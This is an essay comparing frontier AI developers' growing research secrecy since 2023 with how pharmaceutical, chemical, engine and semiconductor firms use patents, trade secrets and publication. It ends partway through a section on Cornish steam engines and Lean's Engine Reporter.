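# AI companies' research secrecy compared with pharmaceuticals, chemicals, engines and semiconductors

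## How companies protect research: patents, secrecy and publication

Research secrecy is a company's practice of withholding what it has learned from its own research, such as how to make a product or what harm the product may do. Most industries that depend on research keep such secrets, and most of them also file patents and publish scientific papers.

Research secrecy has become a public issue in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, once published most of their methods and now withhold many of them. Drug makers, chemical firms, engine builders and chipmakers have had to decide what to publish for much longer. Did they also become more secretive, and if so, do their reasons apply to AI?

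Industrial research has always mixed disclosure with secrecy. Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano (2018) found that 84% of the firms in their sample had contributed to at least one scientific publication between 2011 and 2015, and that 58% of the firms' papers had academic co-authors. A company may also publish fewer papers because it does less science, not because it has become more secretive. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* documents a drop in publications by company scientists across a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. It attributes the drop mainly to large firms doing less science, and to a lesser extent to changes in publishing habits. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies in *Why do firms publish?* and left open whether company publishing is still falling, since some industries now publish more.

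### Four ways to profit from research

When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, rivals who learn of it can use it too, often at a fraction of the original cost. Economists call this a spillover, meaning a benefit that one organisation's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Appropriability is the degree to which a company can keep the profits from its own research. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2012), in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, survey how firms try to protect those profits. They note that copying can be expensive even for an imitator who already has the relevant knowledge.

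A government grants a patent in return for publication of how an invention works. The patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using the invention, usually for 20 years from filing. Rivals can read the patent but still lack the inventor's tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that documents do not fully convey, so a chemist working from a patent may get a poor yield. Protection depends on how precisely a patent can define the invention. A chemical formula does this well, which helps explain why drug companies value patents. In information technology the boundaries of an invention are often unclear, and Hall and colleagues count this among the reasons why firms there do not use patents mainly to earn back their research spending.

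A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner registers and publishes nothing, the protection has no fixed end, and it can cover unfinished work that no patent office would accept. But it gives no exclusive right. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's guide to trade secrets, the owner can act against theft or breach of confidence, but not against a competitor who reaches the same result independently. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it, is generally lawful too. Secrecy therefore suits processes better than products, as Searle (2021) points out in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*, a review for the UK's Intellectual Property Office. Competitors can buy a product and take it apart, while the process stays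 inside the factory.

Secrecy also costs money, for example when firms divide work so that few people understand all of it. Hall and colleagues mention Thomas's English Muffins, where reportedly only seven employees knew every step of the recipe. This came out in a court case after one of the seven accepted a job with a competitor.

Some inventors rely on neither right and simply stay ahead. They profit during their lead time, the period before rivals catch up. A launch shows rivals that the product can be made, and perhaps roughly how, but the inventor may have its next version ready by the time they act on this. In some of the models that Hall and colleagues review, rivals are also slow because each hopes another will pay for the costly reverse engineering first, after which everyone could copy cheaply. The inventor has the market to itself while they wait.

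A company can also show its methods quite freely if it controls something that a copier lacks, such as a very efficient factory or a sales and service network that customers already depend on. Ford encouraged wide disclosure of its moving assembly line in 1913 and had no patent on it, yet competitors did not learn enough to copy it fully. The economists Anton and Yao interpret this openness as a signal to rivals that Ford's costs were too low to challenge. Hall and colleagues find the example interesting but doubt that Ford could have patented the line, since the innovation was essentially organisational.

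Firms routinely combine these methods. A laptop can contain hundreds of inventions, each with its own protection, and a chemical company can patent a compound while keeping secret the best way to make it. DuPont's lawsuit against Kolon Industries, which reached a verdict in a Virginia federal court in 2011, concerned 149 trade secrets about making a single fibre, Kevlar.

### The patent bargain

An inventor who describes an invention in public before filing a patent application can destroy its novelty and lose the chance to patent it, although some countries allow a grace period, typically of six or twelve months. WIPO's *How to Protect Inventions through Patents* calls confidentiality before filing "absolutely essential".

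The inventor then files an application, which must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to carry it out. It must also contain claims, which define the scope of the right. Virtually all countries give the patent to whoever files first, even if a competitor files only one day later. A patent holds only in the countries or regions that have granted it, but for 12 months after filing, the inventor can apply abroad and keep the original filing date.

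Examiners check whether the invention is new, non-obvious and useful, and their objections often lead the applicant to narrow the claims. In most countries, the patent office publishes the application 18 months after filing, even if examination is still under way. According to *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024), about half of applications never lead to a patent, so many firms give rivals a description of their work and receive no right in return.

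The United States adopted this rule late. Before the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, its patent office kept applications confidential and published only granted patents. According to *Requests for Nonpublication*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual, an applicant can still ask the office not to publish, but must certify at filing that it has not sought and will not seek protection for the invention anywhere that publishes applications after 18 months. A company that sells worldwide would give up valuable protection abroad by making that commitment.

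If the application passes examination, the office grants the patent. The owner pays renewal fees, generally every year, and has to find and sue infringers itself. Hall and colleagues report that a patent case in Britain typically costs the two sides a total of £1 million to £6 million. Protection ends 20 years after filing, and anyone may then use the invention commercially. The years of examination count toward the 20. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents notes that some countries extend the term for products that had to wait for official approval before sale.

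A patent's published text can save rivals from repeating the research, help them look for a way around the claims, and let them copy the invention quickly once the patent expires. Economists disagree about how much firms learn from patent documents. Disclosure may also benefit the patenting firm. Boot and Vladimirov argue that published applications show competitors where a company is heading, which makes it easier for them to avoid competing with it head-on. Customers may be worse off, since less competition tends to mean higher prices.

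### Why companies publish without a legal duty

Many scientists want to publish, and employers who want to hire them must take this into account. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, analyse the tension between firms and employees with what economists call a "taste for science". This preference is reflected in pay. One study in the review by Rotolo and colleagues followed postdoctoral biologists through a job search and found that more science-oriented firms paid lower wages. Another found that firms are likely to pay extra when they restrict publishing, especially to researchers who consider themselves gifted or who trained at a highly ranked institution.

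Publishing also gives a company access to what outsiders know. Academics share data and early results more readily with people who reciprocate, and may shut out company researchers who share nothing in return. A paper may also interest university groups in a problem the company faces. They may then carry out follow-on research that the company would have found too expensive or too risky, and the company can benefit from the results without paying for the work.

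Companies also publish to build their reputation. Investors and partners who cannot judge a company's science themselves can take acceptance by a good journal as a sign of its quality, and for a start-up this signal can cost less than a patent. Papers also help to sell products, especially in medicine, where doctors trust a leading journal more than an advertisement and regulators want evidence. A study in the same review counted about 19 publications and 23 patents per drug for new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2004.

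In defensive publication, a company publishes a result so that nobody else can patent it. Patent offices compare each application with the "prior art", or what was already public, so a published result no longer counts as new. A trade secret doesn't stop others from patenting the same invention. In an example from WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets, one company keeps its process for making a compound secret, and another inventor who arrives at the same process can patent it. Merck's release of human gene data in 1994 kept others from patenting genes that its drug research needed. A firm that is losing a patent race can also publish so that the leader needs a larger advance to get a patent, though the published results may help the leader make that advance. Rotolo and colleagues found that researchers have tested this motive for publishing the least. Much of the case for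 it comes from theory.

A company can publish research while leaving out the detail that a rival would need, and it can use a paper to hint at how much more it knows. In a model by Gambardella and Hall (2006), free sharing within a group can also break down if a member decides to keep its contribution private. Such defection becomes more likely as the group grows, or as one member's contribution becomes more valuable. Leading researchers can hold the group together by establishing a norm of contributing, and so can a licence that requires users to keep the work open.

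### A worked example

Suppose a firm has made an invention that will earn it $100 million if no other firm can use it, and $20 million if rivals copy it. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

In this example, an invention is worth $100 million if protected and $20 million if rivals copy it. A patent costs $6 million to obtain and defend and has a 70% chance of surviving lawsuits and attempts to design around it, so its expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 6 = $70 million. Secrecy costs $2 million and works unless rivals reverse-engineer the product. If the chance of that is *r*, secrecy is worth (1 − *r*) × 100 + *r* × 20 − 2, or 98 − 80*r*, in millions of dollars. Publication lets everyone copy the invention, which leaves $20 million, but it also brings $25 million through easier hiring, a better reputation and outsiders' improvements, so it is worth $45 million.

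| Choice | 10% chance of reverse engineering | 90% chance of reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | $70 million | $70 million |
| Secrecy | **$90 million** | $26 million |
| Publication | $45 million | $45 million |

The firm should keep the invention secret if the chance of reverse engineering is below 35%, and patent it if the chance is higher. At 90%, secrecy is worse than both patenting and publishing. Publishing becomes the best choice if patents are also weak. A patent with only a 30% chance of holding up would be worth $38 million, and at a 90% chance of reverse engineering the firm would do best to publish.

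The table leaves out the risk that a rival makes the same invention, patents it and shuts the firm out entirely. If the chance of that is one in four, then even with reverse engineering at 10%, secrecy is worth only 0.75 × 92 − 2 = $67 million, less than the patent.

In Anton and Yao's 2004 economic model, one innovator has found a way to cut production costs and one imitator could copy it. Anything the innovator discloses helps the imitator cut its costs too. If the innovator has a patent, the imitator risks paying damages at an expected rate *g* = *γτ*, where *γ* is the probability that a court finds infringement and *τ* is the royalty it then imposes on the imitator's revenue. If the invention is small, the saving from copying does not justify that risk, so the innovator can patent it and disclose everything. If the invention is large, copying is profitable even after damages, so when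 *g* is low the innovator does better to forgo a patent and keep much of the knowledge secret.

This conclusion can reverse when rivals do their own research. Kultti and colleagues showed in 2006 that if a firm in this position does not patent its invention, a competitor may. In a later model by Mosel, firms always patent large inventions but not small ones, which do not repay the filing costs. Hall and colleagues think Mosel's result fits reality much better, though they suspect that whether a firm can keep the invention secret at all matters more in practice.

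Customers who use an AI model over the internet cannot inspect its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. But they can collect its answers, and a rival can use these for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but may still say little about how they trained them.

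### Secrecy about methods and secrecy about harm

Everything so far has been about methods, meaning knowledge of how a product is designed and made. For AI, this means the architecture, data, training procedure and computing used. Safety findings are test results, incidents and other evidence about the harm a product may do. A company guards a method because competitors could use it. It also has a reason to hide a bad safety finding, since customers, courts or regulators could act on it. Competitors may waste money repeating work that was kept secret, but users may get hurt if they aren't told about a danger.

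Trade secret law does not clearly separate commercial secrets from evidence of harm. According to WIPO's guide, failed attempts to control a medicine's adverse reactions can qualify as a trade secret, because competitors who knew of them could avoid repeating them. Searle notes that large drug companies such as GSK and AstraZeneca may use trade secrets to protect test results. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to withhold evidence of harm, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that is its main reason.

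Patents do little to reveal evidence of harm. An applicant must explain how to carry out the invention, but the main conditions WIPO lists do not include reporting the harm it may do. Voluntary publication may not reveal it either, because a company that publishes to impress customers and regulators has good reason to put its favourable results first.

An industry can be open about its methods and secretive about harm, or the reverse, so its record on each should be judged separately. A chemical company that kept a manufacturing recipe secret for decades may be a fair precedent for an AI developer that withholds its training procedure, but not for one that withholds a test result showing that its model is dangerous.

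## What AI companies published and withheld, 2012 to 2026

Google published selectively long before it became a leader in AI. In 2003 its engineers described the Google File System, which stores very large files across many cheap machines. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) explained how the company spreads a computation over thousands of machines. By then Google's programmers had written hundreds of MapReduce programs and were running more than a thousand jobs a day, so Google already relied on the system when competitors learned of it. Competitors also had to write their own code, because the paper gave them only the design.

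Three Google researchers, Spector, Norvig and Petrov, later defended this way of working in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (2012). The paper put the company's output at 13 papers in 2003, 130 in 2006 and 279 in 2011. The researchers wrote that publishing brought Google feedback and collaborators and helped educate its future employees. They admitted that people sometimes criticised the company for publishing too little, and explained that its researchers could also have an impact through products. They said the early papers on MapReduce and the file system described "high-level ideas", which Google followed with open-source code for particular parts.

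### The open years

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a large margin with a neural network called AlexNet. Google bought their start-up the next year, and all three joined the company. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) treats the purchase as an early sign that AI research was moving from universities to firms with large amounts of computing power.

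Money alone was not enough to recruit these academics. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that the firms also promised recruits they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. Economists had observed this wish to publish, which they called a "taste for science", among researchers in other industries. For about a decade it made AI unusually open for a commercial field. University researchers read the companies' papers and built on them, and the companies then hired some of those researchers.

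In 2015 Google went beyond publishing papers and released TensorFlow, the software its own teams used for machine learning. Google said in its announcement, *TensorFlow*, that it was releasing the software so that researchers could exchange ideas faster "through working code rather than just research papers". Google probably gave up little by doing this. A rival with the software still lacked Google's data centres and data, and engineers who learned TensorFlow elsewhere could start work at Google without retraining.

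In hindsight, Google gave away more with the Transformer paper. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the neural network design behind nearly all later language models. They gave the layer sizes, training settings, hardware and training time, and they released code. Google also applied for a patent, but anyone could read the paper and try the method. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and Albergotti credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of large language models.

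Publishing the Transformer in 2017 may not have been a mistake for Google. At the time, the design was a better way to translate sentences, and the paper's main results were about translation. Google could not have known that it would keep improving as companies added data and computing power. Google also gained from the openness, since outsiders improved the method and the company's reputation attracted researchers. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had a similar reputation. It produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to a count by the search start-up Zeta Alpha cited by the news site Sifted.

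### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the change of 2023

OpenAI's 75-page paper on GPT-3, published in May 2020, states that the largest model had 175 billion parameters, or weights. It also gives the model's number of layers, its learning rate and the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI listed the sources of the training data, 60% of which came from a filtered crawl of the web, but never identified two collections of books. It withheld the weights and sold access to the model over the internet. A well-funded competitor could have used the paper as a plan for a similar model.

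The GPT-4 report of March 2023 is longer but much less useful to such a competitor. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained on public and licensed data. It declined to give the model's size or any other details of the architecture, hardware, amount of computing, make-up of the data or training method. It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. OpenAI still published at least some of its safety findings, and the report includes pages of test results and a long "system card" about the model's risks.

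The two stated reasons are hard to separate, because a training recipe that helps a competitor also helps a reckless developer. OpenAI had already cited safety when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. Sutskever, as OpenAI's chief scientist, later told the technology site The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so freely. He argued that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, "it just does not make sense to open-source". This argument about future systems applies better to training methods and weights than to some of the other things OpenAI left out, such as a list of data sources, which would not obviously make anyone more dangerous.

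But such a list could attract lawsuits. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relayed Sutskever's remarks in 2023, mentions legal liability for copyrighted training material as another reason for secrecy. Anthropic later settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

Google tightened its rules in the same months. Citing a Washington Post report, Fox Business describes a new policy under which Google's researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products. One motive was the suspicion that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly by using Google's papers. The policy resembles what Google had done with MapReduce twenty years earlier. Google had even presented such delays as an advantage, saying on its publications page that testing an idea in a real product often makes for a stronger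 paper. Using findings in products before publishing them was already common, but in 2023 it became a requirement, in a field whose researchers had got used to publishing at once.

Albergotti reported that by February 2024 the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google said little about the inner workings of Gemini, its most advanced family of models. Anthropic told him it was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the one large exception he found. It still published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models.

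### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which by then combined DeepMind with Google's main AI research group, had made publishing even harder. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

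Six months is short by the standards of other industries. Patent offices usually keep an application confidential for 18 months, and a six-month delay would matter little to a drug company. In AI, where a company may replace its best model within months, the same delay can remove much of a paper's commercial value. The tougher review may matter more in the long run, because it can stop a paper from ever appearing, while the embargo only delays it.

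DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that the review also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, as well as work that revealed valuable techniques. If they are right, the same review now covers both trade secrets and some safety findings, and a manager can hold back an embarrassing result for what looks like a commercial reason. However, the accounts come from a few people, most of them unnamed, and do not show how many papers DeepMind stopped or delayed.

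Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under the reported embargo she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists around the world use it. It may not be the best example, since the embargo concerned generative AI that competes with other companies' products, and AlphaFold never competed with those products.

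Some staff disliked the laboratory's new direction more than any particular rule. One former engineer told Nolan that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", but that Google then asked them to build products.

The rules may have driven researchers away. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Google DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of the hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who wrote the MapReduce paper together, left in August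 2026 to found a start-up with two colleagues.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that these losses coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The data suggest a link between the rules and the departures but do not prove it. Current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Fortune (2026) also reported missed deadlines for the Gemini 3.5 Pro model and a staff revolt over defence work.

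The leavers' destinations suggest that publication rules were not the main reason they left. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies also withhold methods, so a researcher who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to choose either. The rules may better explain the departures of those who founded their own companies, where they could decide what to publish.

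Zeki also compared the specialities of people who joined and left DeepMind. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners, while DeepMind grew stronger in robotics and machine learning for science. This is roughly what one would expect if an embargo on generative AI papers put people off, but equally if competitors were paying the most for language-model experts, as they were. Separating the two explanations would require comparing researchers with similar skills and outside offers, only some of whom faced the embargo.

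### Measuring the change

Stories about individual companies may exaggerate a trend, so several groups have tried to measure it. The broadest attempt, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on what each disclosed about its flagship foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build. A company that satisfies all 100 indicators scores 100. Of these indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing, energy and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, its tests and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

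The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

Part of this drop comes from changes in how the team measured. It rewrote the indicators for 2025, so scores from the two years are not fully comparable. It also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the lower half. In 2024 every company had to submit a report about itself, and companies used these reports to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 some companies, including Mistral, sent no report, and the team searched for the information itself. This may account for some of Mistral's fall.

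Meta's fall is harder to dismiss, because the company released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Some individual disclosures also disappeared, regardless of how the indicators were worded. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the amount of computing (6 × 10²³ operations) and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, although it had one of the highest overall scores that year.

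The industry was most secretive about training data, computing, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. Most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but they often left out the prompts and code that an outsider would need to repeat a test. A company could therefore get credit for publishing a safety test that nobody else could check. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or had seen it before.

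*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. It divides credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, Google DeepMind produced 969 papers, Microsoft 369, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic between 62 and 64 each.

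Strauss and colleagues saw some evidence of a broad decline in publishing between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have been deliberately holding papers back, and that its move from pure research to building Gemini probably also played a part. The second explanation involves less publishable science rather than more secrecy, which is also what economists found in the earlier decline of corporate publishing. Output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no products to protect from Google. Something other than corporate secrecy must have lowered those universities' numbers, perhaps a change in topics or in how the database collects papers, and it may have lowered DeepMind's too.

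The count also depends heavily on which sources are searched. OpenAlex, the public database that supplied most of the papers, contains nothing from Anthropic, which publishes much of its research on its own website. Strauss and colleagues therefore gathered papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do the same for Meta, and they left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks.

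Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to employment data held by the US Census Bureau to track 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, including those who had stopped publishing. People who leave a university may differ from those who stay, so the study compared researchers who moved to industry with researchers who moved from one academic job to another. It matched them by field, age and year, and followed each for three years before and after the move.

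Three years after moving from academia to industry, researchers wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics patent anything. The chance that a researcher patented at all in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing a paper fell by 30 points. Earnings rose by 63% relative to researchers who changed jobs within academia.

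These numbers don't measure the recent secrecy, because the researchers moved to industry between 2004 and 2018, when AI companies were at their most open. Even then, a researcher who joined a company could expect to publish far less. Employers surely blocked some papers, but many researchers must simply have been working on products. Any work they patented was also made public in the patent.

According to the same study, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average academic in 2001 and about 22% as many in 2019. If that is right, AI research was becoming less public per researcher well before any company announced an embargo, because more researchers worked in industry, where they publish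 less.

### What remains open

AI research as a whole has become more open about code and data. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. It found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the number of papers grew from 1,206 to 12,026 a year.

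This can be consistent with the falling transparency scores because the conferences receive only what authors submit, so a company that keeps its best method secret does not lower the figure. "Open data" in the study also means that the authors used a public dataset, not necessarily that they released one. Daniel Zhang, who manages policy initiatives at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in Albergotti's article that big technology companies still publish many papers, but that the papers are less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

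Chinese developers are the largest exception to the secrecy among leading AI companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, and some of their technical reports contain the kind of detail that OpenAI stopped giving after GPT-3. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the number of parameters (671 billion, of which the model uses 37 billion at a time), the amount of training text and the hours of chip time. It also explains several techniques for training cheaply, which other companies could learn from at once.

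Weights and training recipes are only part of what a company knows. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, warns against assuming that a developer who releases weights is open about everything else. The three most influential open-weight developers in the index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 points, well below the overall average. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also released weights, averaged 81. A user who has the weights can run a model, modify it and test it for dangerous behaviour, but cannot work out from them which texts the developer used or which risks it looked for.

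Safety research is the other large exception. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their work on safety and reliability than any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied. This category includes alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, and interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside them. It made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. A developer gives away little by publishing such work and gains a reputation for care, which may impress customers, regulators and recruits.

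But a company can publish safety research without reporting how safe its own products are. It can describe a new technique for detecting deception, for example, without disclosing how often its chatbot deceives customers. Only about 4% of the corporate papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk once a model is in use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They counted 8 papers on misinformation from the companies and 53 from the universities, after dividing credit among authors. The companies have records of how people use their models, which the universities mostly lack.

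### What each company discloses

The index allows a comparison of companies, but its scores describe the flagship models of 2025. For example, the index team complained about late documents for Gemini 2.5, but by the summer of 2026 Google was struggling to finish Gemini 3.5 Pro. The table therefore combines the scores with what is known of each company's publication practices, some more recent than the scores and some older.

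| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | What it has made public | What it has withheld or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Down 14 points since 2024 | Research papers, blog posts and system cards | Architecture, data and computing, since GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Down 5 points | Safety research; nearly everything OpenAI discloses, and more | Findings about capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Down 6 points (scored as Google) | Hundreds of papers; a technical report on Gemini 2.5, published late | Some generative AI papers, for six months |
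| Meta | 31, down from 60 | Model weights | Any technical report on Llama 4 |
| DeepSeek | Lower half | Model weights; detailed technical reports | Energy use, carbon emissions and water use |
| Alibaba | Lower half | Model weights | Energy use, carbon emissions and water use |
| xAI | 14 | Little that the index counts | Training data, risks and steps to reduce them |
| IBM | 95 | Model weights; enough detail to replicate its training data | Little that the index counts |

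Meta and OpenAI have fallen the most. Among the six companies that the index has scored every year, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI dropped from second to fifth. Anthropic is now slightly ahead of OpenAI in almost every area. The only indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not were a reward programme for people who report flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting users' data.

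Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed none of the key figures on energy, carbon or water. There may be a commercial reason, since competitors might be able to estimate the amount of computing from a company's energy use, but the figures would also interest people who live near a data centre and pay for electricity.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable model the way OpenAI and Google do. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

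## Steam engines and jet engines

In 1811, mine owners in Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, began publishing monthly figures on how well their steam engines worked. A patent that had given one firm control of the most efficient design had ended eleven years earlier. Cornish engineers thus worked on much the same machine first under a strict patent and then with very little secrecy.

### Watt's condenser and the Cornish royalties

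Cornish mine owners needed engines to pump water out of their deep copper and tin mines. Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine, the first practical one, filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it so that the steam condensed. This left a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. The engine wasted much of its coal reheating the cylinder for each stroke. Nuvolari (2001) points out in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* that this hardly mattered at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap. In Cornwall the waste was expensive, because coal had to be shipped from Wales.

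James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented this separate condenser in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. The best Newcomen engines, improved by the engineer John Smeaton, had a duty of 7 to 10 million. Watt's engine reached 18 million at first and later 26 million.

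Watt and his partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, made few of the engine parts themselves. They supplied drawings, supervised construction and sold some components at cost. According to *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004), they put up 49 pumping engines in Cornish mines between 1777 and 1801. Their profit came from an annual royalty of one-third of what a mine saved on coal compared with using a Newcomen engine for the same work.

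That comparison depended on which Newcomen engine they chose. Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844) gives the agreed standard as a duty of 7,037,800. This left out Smeaton's improvements, which would have added another 40 or 50%. If a Watt engine with a duty of 20 million burned 100 bushels of coal, an engine at the agreed standard would have needed 284, so the mine owed the price of about 61. An engine with Smeaton's improvements would have needed only about 200, and the mine would have owed the price of about 33. Mine owners later complained about this. They also disliked paying most in winter, when they had the most water to pump and the mines earned least.

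Cornish engineers had their own ideas for improving the steam engine. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented a "compound" engine, which used the steam in one cylinder and then again in a second. He later found that it ran much better with a separate condenser, which he could not use without infringing Watt's patent. Edward Bull built simplified Watt engines without a licence. Boulton and Watt sued Bull, who argued that the patent did not describe the invention well enough, a complaint rivals later made about chemical patents too. The courts upheld Watt's patent in 1799, a year before it expired, and the owners of other unlicensed engines agreed to pay. After 1800 the Cornish mines ordered nothing more from Boulton and Watt.

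### Lean's Engine Reporter

For about a decade after the royalties ended, the mine owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly report on the engines' design and performance. They wanted good designs to spread quickly and the engineers to compete. They gave the job to Joel Lean, a respected manager, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* continued until 1904, mostly under his descendants. It listed each engine's cylinder size, load, number and length of strokes, coal consumption and duty, with a short description of the design.

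The duty figures also show how much of the coal's energy the engines used. Molesworth, in *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for Civil and Mechanical Engineers*, gives the weight of a bushel of Welsh coal as 94 pounds. A pound of good coal releases about 14,000 British thermal units of heat, and each unit is equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work. A bushel therefore contains 94 × 14,000 × 778, or about 1,024 million foot-pounds. An engine with a duty of 50 million turned 50 ÷ 1,024, or 4.9%, of this energy into lifted water. (Nuvolari's 2001 paper puts the bushel at 84 pounds, which would make it 5.5%, but his later figures fit the heavier bushel.)

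| Engine | Duty, in millions | Share of the coal's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Old Newcomen engine, the standard for Watt's royalties | 7.0 | 0.7% |
| Watt's pumping engine, once fully developed | 26 | 2.5% |
| Average engine in the *Reporter*, 1813 | 19.5 | 1.9% |
| Average engine in the *Reporter*, 1838 | 48.7 | 4.8% |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | 100 | 9.8% |

Some of the early gains came from looking after the engines. One Boulton and Watt engine, at the Stray Park mine, doubled its duty from 16 to 32 million within three years of first appearing in the reports. At the Dolcoath mine, the annual coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, although the mine was running more engines by then. The average in the first reports was also low. A survey in 1798 had already found an average of about 17 million, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history.

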